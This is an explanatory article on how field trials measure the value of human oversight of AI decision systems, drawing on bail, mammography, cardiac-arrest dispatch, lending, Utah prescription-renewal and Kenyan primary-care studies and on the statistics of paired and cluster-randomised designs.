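# Field trials of human oversight of deployed AI systems

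## What does a field trial of human oversight compare?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can check, approve, correct or override what the system recommends or does. Courts, hospitals and employers rely on it when they use AI in important decisions, and in some places the law requires it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises the European Union's AI Act as expecting overseers to watch for anomalies, guard against relying too heavily on the system, and intervene or disregard its output when necessary. This requirement rests on the assumption that decisions are better when a person oversees the system. A field trial tests that assumption in real work by having the usual staff handle their usual cases, with some randomly assigned to work with the AI and others without it.

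A field trial of human oversight compares three decision systems. In the human-alone system, a person decides without the AI. In the AI-alone system, the AI's output takes effect without human review. In the human-with-AI system, the two work together, which they can do in different ways. For example, a doctor might read an AI's diagnosis before examining the patient, or only after writing down her own, and there is no reason to expect the same error rate in both cases. A trial therefore has to fix one configuration, which specifies who acts first, who decides, and what information each one gets.

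### Ways of dividing the work

In the most familiar setup, the AI advises and a person decides. At a first court hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge either releases an arrestee on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in which the judge received, for a random selection of hearings, a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or be arrested again. The advice changed some decisions, but not many, as the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of hearings where it was hidden and about 25% where it was shown.

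A second possibility is that the AI acts, but a person must approve its actions or may veto them. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, use the example of a car that waits for the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless the driver objects. They call the required approval a gate and the veto a switch; engineers often describe the human as "in the loop" for a gate and "on the loop" for a switch. An older scale of automation levels puts the two next to each other, which understates the difference. If the driver stops paying attention, the car stops changing lanes but keeps choosing its own routes. A trial that treated the two as one condition would average over these opposite kinds of failure.

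AI can also sort the cases that people review. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored scans from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those that scored 10 went to two readers, while the rest went to one, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The trial randomised 105,934 women. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 under double reading. A radiologist still reads every scan, but a score that is too low removes the second reader, who might have caught a cancer the first one missed.

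Finally, the AI may check a person's work. At clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, a language model reads notes as the clinician types and flags diagnoses or treatments that seem inconsistent with national guidelines. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer named Njeri, listening to an infant through her stethoscope, heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day, and she credited the tool. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

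The order of work affects accuracy even when the people and the AI stay the same. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, the answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without AI help. The separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. People who disagreed with correct AI advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the tie-breakers sided with the correct AI in 71% of disagreements. However, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a second person, and the tie-breakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. Berger and his co-authors constructed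 the procedure afterwards from existing judgments, so the study doesn't show how it would work on a busy ward.

### Uplift and complementarity

Uplift is how much better people perform with the AI than alone. Complementarity, which much of the literature calls synergy, requires people with the AI to outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Suppose people are right in 80% of cases, the AI in 88%, and the two together in 85%. The uplift is five percentage points, but there is no complementarity, because the AI would have done three points better with nobody overseeing it. The arrangement would look like a success in an evaluation that compared it only with people working alone.

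The three lost points come from cases where the person and the AI disagree. Suppose that, out of 1,000 cases, both would be right in 720, only the person in 80, only the AI in 160, and neither in 40. These figures reproduce the 80% and the 88%. Suppose also that any answer they agree on stands. If the overseer keeps her own answer in 50 of the 80 cases where only she was right, and accepts the AI's in 80 of the 160 where only it was right, the pair gets 720 + 50 + 80 = 850 cases right. Compared with the AI alone, she has corrected 50 errors and introduced 80. If she had resolved every disagreement correctly, the pair would have reached 96%.

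*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) builds a formal theory from records of whether the person's own judgment, the AI's output and the final decision were correct in each case. It proves that complementarity depends on whether people and AI can identify and correct one another's errors, and that good accuracy on both sides is not enough. In seven clinical case studies, it also found what it calls a "dominance trap", in which people working with a much more accurate AI can make fewer of the corrections on which any further gain depends.

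Accuracy gives all errors equal weight, but most organisations consider some errors worse than others. The errors in the same 1,000 cases are either false alarms (acting unnecessarily) or misses (failing to act when needed). The split below is invented but matches the totals above.

| Decision system | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss counts the same as a false alarm | Cost if a miss counts as ten false alarms |
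|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-alone | 160 | 40 | 200 | 560 |
| AI-alone | 90 | 30 | 120 | 390 |
| Human-with-AI | 135 | 15 | 150 | 285 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, AI alone is best. If a miss is ten times as bad, human-with-AI is best, because the overseer halved the AI's misses while adding 45 false alarms. The best option changes when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. The data can't determine which ratio is right. Someone has to decide how many needless biopsies are worth one cancer found in time, preferably before seeing which system the answer favours.

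Ben-Michael and colleagues formalize this by defining a decision system's loss as its share of misses plus its share of false alarms multiplied by a weight, which represents how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. They then ask for which weights the data can rule out one system or the other. In Dane County, a false alarm was cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. With the two kinds of error weighted equally, showing the judge the recommendation left the judge's error rate unchanged. The recommendation formula on its own did worse than the judge, largely because it called for unnecessary cash bail. These comparisons took some statistical work because the court never learns how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, a problem known as selective labels.

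### Why chance has to do the assigning

Njeri's catch was real, but it cannot show what the tool does on average. Measuring that directly would require knowing each patient's outcome both with the tool and without it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Only one of them occurs, so nobody can observe the tool's effect on an individual patient.

Random assignment gets around the problem for groups. It makes the groups similar on average, even in ways nobody recorded, so the results of one group can stand in for what would have happened to the other. Each group assigned to a configuration is an arm of the trial. The Kenyan trial, published as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to the arm with AI and 51 to the arm without, and their 9,691 patients entered the same arms as their officers. The patients of one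 officer form a cluster, a group that enters an arm together. Because a careful officer's patients tend to do well and a careless officer's patients badly, the 9,691 patients provide less information than the same number assigned one by one.

The result was less encouraging than the infant's case. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI arm and 2.0% in the other arm, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Chance could easily explain the difference.

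Officers in such a trial are free to ignore the AI, and some will. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every case in the arm to which it was randomly assigned, whether or not anyone used the AI, even though this can dilute the measured effect. Officers who heed alerts may be more conscientious or have quieter clinics, so comparing only their patients with the other arm would bring back the differences that random assignment removed. The analysis measures the effect of making the AI available to a workforce that will use it unevenly, which is also what a manager must decide whether to do.

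Many organisations instead compare results before and after they install the system. Suppose a clinic's rate of diagnostic errors falls from 12% to 9% in the six months after the AI arrives. The season may have changed the mix of illnesses, the clinic may have hired better staff, or the new software may have changed how people record mistakes. If managers bought the AI because of an unusually bad winter, some improvement would have followed anyway, since extreme periods tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these explanations from the effect of the AI. Running both arms of a trial at the same time makes this possible, because whatever else is changing affects both. In the Kenya trial, both arms enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025, so an outbreak in May would have reached them both.

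### What the laboratory has found

Most of the existing evidence comes from experiments outside the workplace. The best-known synthesis is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. The researchers registered their plan in advance and searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the combination. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, containing 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the individual scores.

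The combinations did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second benchmark is demanding and slightly unfair, because picking the higher of two noisy averages after the event favours whichever was raised by chance. The gain over people alone may also be somewhat inflated, since there were signs that studies in which AI helps people are more likely to be published.

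The average combines two opposite effects. Where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but where the AI alone did better, adding a person lowered performance below the AI's (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same interface. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%; on pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. They do not conclude that overseers should be removed whenever the AI does better alone. Uplift remains the relevant measure where law or ethics rules out full automation, and a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth a loss in average accuracy.

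The same team published a successor two years later, covering only generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction. The October run included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Removing outlying experiments shrank the second figure to −0.20. People checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. A larger weakness is that only 171 of the effect sizes came with a test of the AI alone, so more than nine in ten could not have revealed whether the person was holding the AI back. Dividing a task into separate parts for the person and the AI was associated with better results, though the team treats that as a hypothesis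 for new experiments.

The negative figure does not establish a general rule about oversight. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the figure is weak evidence about vetoes or sorting. Combining human and AI judgments can also succeed when their errors differ enough. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written medical cases in which pooled human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than those of either alone.

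### From the laboratory to the workplace

The experiments also often differ from real deployment. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed over 100 papers. Some used medical or legal tasks, while others had people choose medicines for imaginary aliens or count jellybeans in a photograph. Such tasks are easy to control and require no expertise, but the results may not carry over to real applications. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session, with a median of 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right.

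The lack of feedback may have affected the findings. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants feedback on outcomes. In studies where the AI explained its answers, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when participants received no feedback (g = −0.31), and tended to do better when they received it (g = 0.3, though the data are compatible with no gain). None of the studies varied feedback by design, so other differences between the experiments could explain this result. Still, people could become better overseers than the laboratory participants if they learn about their errors at work, or worse if they never do.

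Incentives also differ. A volunteer who overrules the AI risks a small bonus at most, while a radiologist may have to defend the decision to a patient's family. The effect of this difference is hard to predict. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* suggests that people with legal responsibility override too often because they want to contribute something of their own, but following the AI can also be easier to defend afterwards. Time pressure more clearly encourages acceptance, since staff with a full waiting room have little time to check the AI's output. People in a trial may also work differently when they know they are being studied.

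Rare errors are perhaps the hardest condition to reproduce in a laboratory. In the ten datasets behind *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, which is often enough to keep anyone alert. In Swedish screening, fewer than two women per 1,000 had interval cancers under double reading. At that rate, only about one 30-case session in twenty would include such a woman. A laboratory could raise the rate to get usable data, but it would then no longer be testing the vigilance that the job demands.

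Overseers may get better or worse at their task with long use of an AI. In three studies with usable records, the re-analysis of the 74 papers found that participants learned over successive trials to side with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals to learn from. Over months, the same habit could lead overseers to accept the AI's output without checking it, or their own skill could fade until they had nothing independent to add. The pooled estimates in *AutoAnalysis* do not establish what happens to learning or skill retention.

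## How can AI alone be tested when a person must decide?

A trial that compares staff with and without the AI measures uplift, but not whether the staff add anything to the AI. The Kenyan trial had only those two arms because no one would have let a language model treat patients by itself. In most settings where oversight matters, the law, professional rules or caution likewise require a person to decide, so researchers have to estimate how the AI would perform alone in some other way. They can record what the AI would have decided, have people and the AI judge the same cases separately, let the AI's output take effect where the stakes are low enough, or withdraw human review step by step.

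### Recording what the AI would have done

In shadow mode, the AI runs on live cases and its output is logged where the people deciding those cases cannot see it. A trial can keep such a log in every arm. In the human-with-AI arm, researchers log the AI's output before the person sees it and record the final decision beside it. They can then calculate an error rate for AI alone on the same cases that humans decided alone or with AI, without exposing anyone to an unreviewed AI decision.

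An early example is *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which tested a model on emergency calls in Copenhagen. Every second, the model updated its estimate of the probability that the patient's heart had stopped, based on the conversation between caller and dispatcher. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest can send a physician and talk the caller through resuscitation. Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model ran on 169,049 calls. When its estimate crossed a threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it and only logged the time.

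The alerts made little difference. In calls that later proved to be cardiac arrests, dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) with alerts and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without them, a difference that chance could explain. They took about 1.7 minutes to do so in both arms. The researchers had sized the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points. Dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so a gain that large was impossible, and the trial could easily have missed a smaller one.

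The log shows that the model flagged arrests about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised them, and that it flagged all 54 of the arrests that dispatchers in the two arms missed. Comparing only the two arms would have made the model look useless. However, the comparison between the model and dispatchers favours the model, because the trial randomised only calls that the model had flagged. The model therefore necessarily caught every arrest in the sample, and any arrest that a dispatcher caught and the model missed was excluded.

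The fairer comparison uses all 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were cardiac arrests. The model flagged 85.0% of the arrests and dispatchers recognised 77.5%. The model correctly identified 97.4% of the other calls as not being arrests, and dispatchers 99.6%, so the model raised roughly 4,400 false alarms and dispatchers roughly 700. Dispatchers saw the alerts on about half of the flagged calls, so their figures don't purely reflect humans working alone. Blomberg and colleagues also calculated that if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest.

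In shadow mode, no one sent those 1,519 ambulances, so the log doesn't show whether they would have arrived late at other emergencies, or how many of the 54 patients would have lived. It also doesn't show how well the model would have done if it had handled the calls, because the model's input came from callers answering a trained dispatcher's questions. Without the dispatcher, something else would have had to ask whether the patient was breathing, and the callers might have answered differently.

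The difficulty grows when a task has several steps. Suppose an AI recommends raising a drug dose at nine o'clock and the nurse leaves it unchanged. At ten, the AI's next recommendation is for a patient who never got the higher dose. From the first disagreement onwards, the log contains the AI's advice about situations that the nurse created, with no record of how the patient would have fared under the AI's decisions.

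Shadow mode can measure how often the AI's output would have been right on the cases that arose. For this, the AI must receive the inputs it would have had on its own, and the researchers must be able to learn the right answer no matter who made the decision. In Copenhagen, the right answers came from Denmark's national registry of cardiac arrests. In Dane County, some were unknown because of the selective-labels problem, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only put mathematical bounds on some of the formula's errors.

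### Two judgments on the same case

A log that sets the AI's output beside the final decision is a paired design, and pairing saves a great many cases. Take again the invented 1,000 cases in which the overseer corrected 50 of the AI's errors and introduced 80 of her own. The other 870 cases can't favour either system, because both were right or both were wrong. If *b* is the number of cases that only the AI alone gets right, *c* the number that only human-with-AI gets right, and *n* the total, then:

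difference in accuracy = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

With *b* = 80, *c* = 50 and *n* = 1,000, AI alone is more accurate by 3.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1. Two separate arms with the same accuracies would need about 1,800 cases each, or 3,600 in all, to match that precision. The formula treats cases as independent, so it understates the standard error when one overseer handles many of them.

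A fuller paired design also records the person's own judgment before she sees the AI's, so that each case yields a result for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of this design at one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. The researchers trained a model on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. In September 2021, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans drawn from a set of 24. For each loan, the banker rated the risk and recommended whether to invest, then saw the AI's risk rating and answered again. The researchers could score every recommendation because the outcomes of the loans were already known.

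The bankers moved towards the AI but did not simply copy it, and their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases. With the AI, they were about three points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that chance could explain. This is only limited reassurance, because their 270 final recommendations covered just 24 different loans, and a model that happened to do unusually well or badly on those loans would shift the comparison.

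Asking people for an answer both before and after they see the AI's rating also changes the task. The second answer benefits from another look at the loan, regardless of the AI, and some people will defend their first answer. A group that answers twice without seeing the AI's rating would show how much the second look helps. The commitment to a first answer is harder to remove, because bankers who see the rating from the start are doing a different job.

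*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports another lending experiment, in which loan evaluators and an algorithm together made better decisions than either made alone. The pooled laboratory experiments did not find this complementarity on average. The evaluators worked under four conditions, which varied whether they had limited or rich information about the applicant and whether they could see the rationale for the algorithm's recommendation.

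Lu, who teaches at Arizona State University, described the mechanism in an ASU News interview, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, and the gains came from the few cases where evaluators corrected it. Showing evaluators the algorithm's rationale did not make them disagree substantially more often, but it made their overrides more selective. They did best when they overrode the algorithm because its stated reasons seemed to contradict each other. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Together, the evaluators and the algorithm rejected fewer borrowers who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who went on to default.

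The interview gives the direction of these changes but not their size, and "not significantly more" could still mean some increase in bad loans. The finding on rejections also depends on knowing how rejected applicants would have repaid, which a lender normally never learns. The German researchers avoided this problem by using old loans with known outcomes, but their sample therefore contained only borrowers whom somebody had already approved.

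### Letting the AI's output take effect

In the second half of the German experiment, real customers received the advice. In October and November 2021, research assistants recruited visitors to two branches. For each of ten loans, they gave each customer €100 to invest or not. Customers decided once by themselves, received advice, and decided again. The researchers promised to pay at least a tenth of them real money based on one randomly chosen decision. Of the 130 customers in the analysis, 45 received the AI's advice, 42 received advice that bankers had produced with the AI, and 43 received the same joint advice with no mention of the AI.

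The two sets of advice were equally accurate, each right on seven of the ten loans. They gave opposite recommendations on two loans, so each must have been right about one of them. Customers still followed the advice more often when they knew a banker had taken part. The difference was 15.5 percentage points after adjustment for differences between customers and loans. On the four loans where the two sources gave identical recommendations and risk ratings, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79% of the time with a banker involved and 68% with the AI alone. The effect appeared mainly on the riskier loans.

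Yang and colleagues estimate that the banker's involvement raised customers' final payoffs by 45%. This doesn't mean that the average customer received 45% more money, because the estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus one. On that scale, raising a payoff from €0 to €100 counts about fifty times as much as raising it from €100 to €110. The benefit also depended on the advice being mostly right, and the researchers warn that the same trust could hurt customers if the AI were unreliable.

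Customers who thought the advice came from a banker alone followed it about as often as those who knew about the AI, so customers don't seem to have thought a banker using AI was especially accurate. A later online experiment, which gave all 100 participants the same advice and the same stated accuracy, suggested that emotional trust in the banker explained why people followed the advice.

Evaluators using a shadow-mode comparison would have scored both sources at seven out of ten and concluded that the banker added nothing. They would have been right about the accuracy of the advice, but they would have missed that customers treated the same recommendation differently depending on who backed it. Only a trial arm in which people receive the AI's output, and know it comes from the AI, can detect this kind of response.

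To avoid passing on one banker's quirks, the researchers gave customers the most common answer among the bankers who had assessed each loan, but described it as the work of a single banker. Using the most common answer cancels out some individual mistakes, so the joint advice may have been better than what a customer would get with only one banker.

The bank could run a true AI-alone arm because the customers still made the final choice and were investing money they had just been given. Such an arm measures the full effect of replacing one decision system with another, including how everyone reacts to the change. Applying the result to the eventual service means assuming that a small trial resembles it. Customers offered pure AI advice as a novelty in 2021 may behave differently from customers who have had only AI advice for years.

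Lenders have gone further than most organisations in letting algorithms decide, but their experiments don't always test human oversight. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared automated with human underwriting. CUInsight's *A tale of two intelligences* describes the study as a randomised experiment spanning 2 million loan applications. The automated decisions performed better, mostly on complex loans and on those where the underwriter's interests might conflict with the lender's. Because the study compared AI alone with people alone, it doesn't show whether an underwriter who checked the algorithm's decisions would improve them.

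Randomly selecting cases for human review answers that question more directly. At the online lender LendingClub, an algorithm priced loans and a randomly selected subset of borrowers went through human verification. *Second Opinions* (2026) compares them with unreviewed borrowers who had identical visible credit profiles. Human review led to higher interest rates, and the increases predicted later defaults beyond what the algorithm had predicted. The paper attributes this to reviewers spotting risks that the algorithm had missed, but higher payments could also have pushed some borrowers into default. Random selection shows that review changed the rates, but it can't separate these two explanations for the defaults without further assumptions.

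When a person has to sign every decision, a trial can still vary how much freedom that person has. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies machine-generated credit scores to lenders. They gave a random half of the lenders a slider for adjusting the score using their own judgment. The lenders without the slider come close to an AI-alone arm, but they still made the credit decisions and could depart from the score.

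If a trial has no AI-alone arm, researchers have to estimate how the AI would have performed alone. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a small-business lender whose loan officers decide after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more profit beyond the recommendation when they had gathered information that is hard to put into numbers, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. The estimate of the AI's profit alone assumes that a borrower would have been just as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officer's. This assumption is weakest where the officer changed the terms most, because a business that can repay a small loan may be unable to repay a larger one.

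### Taking the reviewer away in stages

Utah is trying to move gradually toward letting AI decide alone. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI there to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, under an agreement that waives some of the state's licensing rules. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it. Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before moving to the second phase, in which a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, clinicians check a random sample.

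Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, reads the contract as covering 250 patients in the first phase and 1,000 in the second, but Fortune (2026) reported 250 renewals for each category of medication, followed by checks on 10%. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that physicians were still reviewing everything seven months into the scheme.

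In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the case when the first wanted more information, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. According to slides from the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other.

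These results would probably have exposed a grossly unsafe system, and they suggest that this one errs towards caution. But they are a weak paired comparison, because the physicians reviewed the AI's recommendation instead of first reaching their own decision. The physicians also worked from information the AI had gathered, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might have had no way of knowing, and the case would count as agreement.

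The 97% agreement rate is higher than the 91% because second physicians saw only the cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, so their opinions could raise the rate but never lower it. They sided with the AI in about two-thirds of those cases. If physicians differ that much, a second physician would probably also have objected to some of the renewals that the first approved, but no second physician reviewed those. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) noted in March that there were no plans for independent evaluation, but the state has since started one.

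About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. With few patients, that is limited evidence of safety. If the true risk per patient is *p*, the chance of seeing no incident among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A clean record with 250 patients is therefore compatible with serious harm to as many as one in 80, and with 1,250 patients to one in 400. In the first phase, the record also reflects both the AI's decisions and the physician's review. When the state's Medical Licensing Board asked for the program to be suspended in April, officials refused, saying that a physician was reviewing every refill. That review would have stopped at least some of the AI's dangerous renewals before they could harm anyone.

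The second phase will provide evidence that shadow mode can't, because patients will take medicines that no physician has yet approved. But Utah's plan has no group whose requests physicians still review first during the same months, so the natural comparison is with the first phase, and much else may change between the two. Later patients may be healthier than the early ones. Doctronic's co-founder has said that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, and the state has already removed one drug from the list. Moving to the next phase because results were good also biases the comparison. A phase that ended well probably benefited from some luck, so the next may look worse even if nothing about the AI has changed.

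The amount of checking also changes. If clinicians go from reviewing every renewal to reviewing one in ten, they will find about 90% fewer errors even if the AI has not improved. The error rate in a random sample is still an unbiased estimate of the overall rate, but it is imprecise. If 1% of renewals are wrong, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no errors.

Utah could fix most of this by randomising the change. At the start of the second phase, a randomly chosen half of the requests would still go to a physician first. Both halves would then involve the same version of the AI, the same drugs and the same months, so any difference in adverse reactions or missed doses too large to be chance would come from removing prior review. Detecting rare harms would still require many patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in some harm from 1% to 2% of patients, each half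 would need about 2,300 people, but the contract's first two phases cover 1,250 in total. Days without medication would be a more practical outcome to measure, since gaps in treatment are common and are the problem the scheme is meant to solve.

Even then, the trial wouldn't show whether missing a doctor's visit harms patients. Physicians use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems, as the Stanford summary notes, and the American College of Physicians says a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. A physician who approves the AI's renewal on a screen doesn't examine the patient, so patients in both halves of the trial would miss that visit alike. Measuring the harm would take a third group, whose members renew their prescriptions through their own doctors.

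## Should cases, people or workplaces be assigned at random?

Utah could randomise individual prescription requests because software would control which ones a physician sees first. Researchers in Copenhagen randomised individual emergency calls, and those in Dane County randomised individual court hearings. When cases are randomised, the same person works with the AI on some cases and without it on others. A strict judge is then equally strict in both arms, so differences between people hardly affect the comparison.

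The weakness of this design is that using the AI on one case can change how people handle later cases without it. If the AI reminds a clinician to check one infant's heart rate, she may check the next infant's without a reminder. The second infant belongs to the human-alone arm but benefits from the AI, which shrinks the measured uplift. A clinician who has come to expect warnings may also look less carefully when the AI is off. The human-alone arm would then do worse than it would with clinicians who had never used the AI, which inflates the measured uplift.

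If researchers randomly assign workers rather than cases, each worker stays in one arm throughout. Assigning whole workplaces also separates colleagues who might pass on what they learn from the AI. Either design is a parallel cluster trial if the clusters (workers or workplaces) in both arms run at the same time for the whole study. Such a trial reduces the influence of one arm on the other, but it needs more cases than a trial that assigns cases individually to reach the same precision.

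The technology sometimes largely determines what researchers can randomise. *Improving Musculoskeletal Care Quality With a Web-Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Hill, Birkinshaw and colleagues, 2026) tested software that guides British general practices through treating joint, back and muscle pain. Once a practice had installed it, every clinician there could open it, so the researchers randomised practices. An AI can also affect something that all cases share. In Copenhagen, an ambulance sent out on a false alarm in one arm would have been unavailable to callers in the other.

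### What clustering costs

Suppose that each of the *m* outcomes in a cluster has variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ, the intracluster correlation. The variance of their average is the sum of *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by *m*²:

variance of a cluster's average = (σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

For *m* unrelated cases, the variance would be σ²/*m*. The factor in square brackets is therefore the price of clustering, and statisticians call it the design effect:

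design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

In the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the 1 represents a case's own variation. Each case shares its cluster with *m* − 1 others, and ρ measures how strongly their outcomes are correlated, which equals the share of all variation that lies between clusters. If ρ is 0, clustering does not reduce precision. If ρ is 1, every case in a cluster has the same outcome, so the design effect equals *m* and the whole cluster provides only as much information as a single case. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would provide the same precision.

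The Kenyan trial analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers, or about 91 each. The table shows how many independent patients this sample was equivalent to under three values of ρ. The values 0.01 and 0.05 are illustrative and fall within the range of 0.01 to 0.10 that *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes as typical when a clinical site or teaching programme delivers the intervention. The lowest value comes from the trial's plan, which assumed a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per officer. The main text of the published article does not report the observed ρ.

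| ρ | Design effect | Effective patients | Effective patients with twice as many per officer | Effective patients with twice as many officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.006 (trial's plan) | 1.5 | 6,200 | 9,300 | 12,400 |
| 0.01 (illustrative) | 1.9 | 4,900 | 6,700 | 9,900 |
| 0.05 (illustrative) | 5.5 | 1,700 | 1,900 | 3,400 |

These values are easier to judge as differences between officers. For a yes-or-no outcome with average rate *p*, the clusters' true rates have a standard deviation of √(ρ*p*(1 − *p*)). If treatment fails in 2% of cases, a ρ of 0.006 means that officers' failure rates typically differ from the average by about one percentage point, and a ρ of 0.05 means about three points. A spread of three points around an average of two would require most officers to have almost no failures and a few to have very many, so 0.05 is probably too pessimistic for this outcome.

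The last two columns both describe a trial with 18,694 patients, but new officers add more information than new patients of the same officers. Each further patient of one officer mostly repeats what earlier patients have shown about that officer. As *m* grows, a cluster's effective size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.05, one officer's patients provide at most as much information as 20 independent patients, so 103 officers could never provide more than 2,060 patients' worth, even if each saw thousands. Hemming, Girling and colleagues (2011), in *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials*, point out that a fixed number of clusters therefore limits how small an effect a trial can detect.

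### The Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues published the Kenyan trial in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Penda Health runs the 16 clinics where it took place, in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers there hold a three-year diploma and often make difficult decisions without a senior colleague to consult. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes and showed a green, yellow or red light depending on how serious any problem was. Officers in the control arm used the same record system with the tool switched off. An earlier quality-improvement study of about 40,000 visits in the same network had linked an almost identical tool to fewer errors. The trial was designed to test whether patients did better.

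The researchers randomised officers because they doubted that anyone could alternate between working with and without the AI. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. A panel of family physicians then decided which reported problems counted as treatment failure, for example a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which arm a patient was in.

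Failures occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures, and a ratio below 1 favours the AI.

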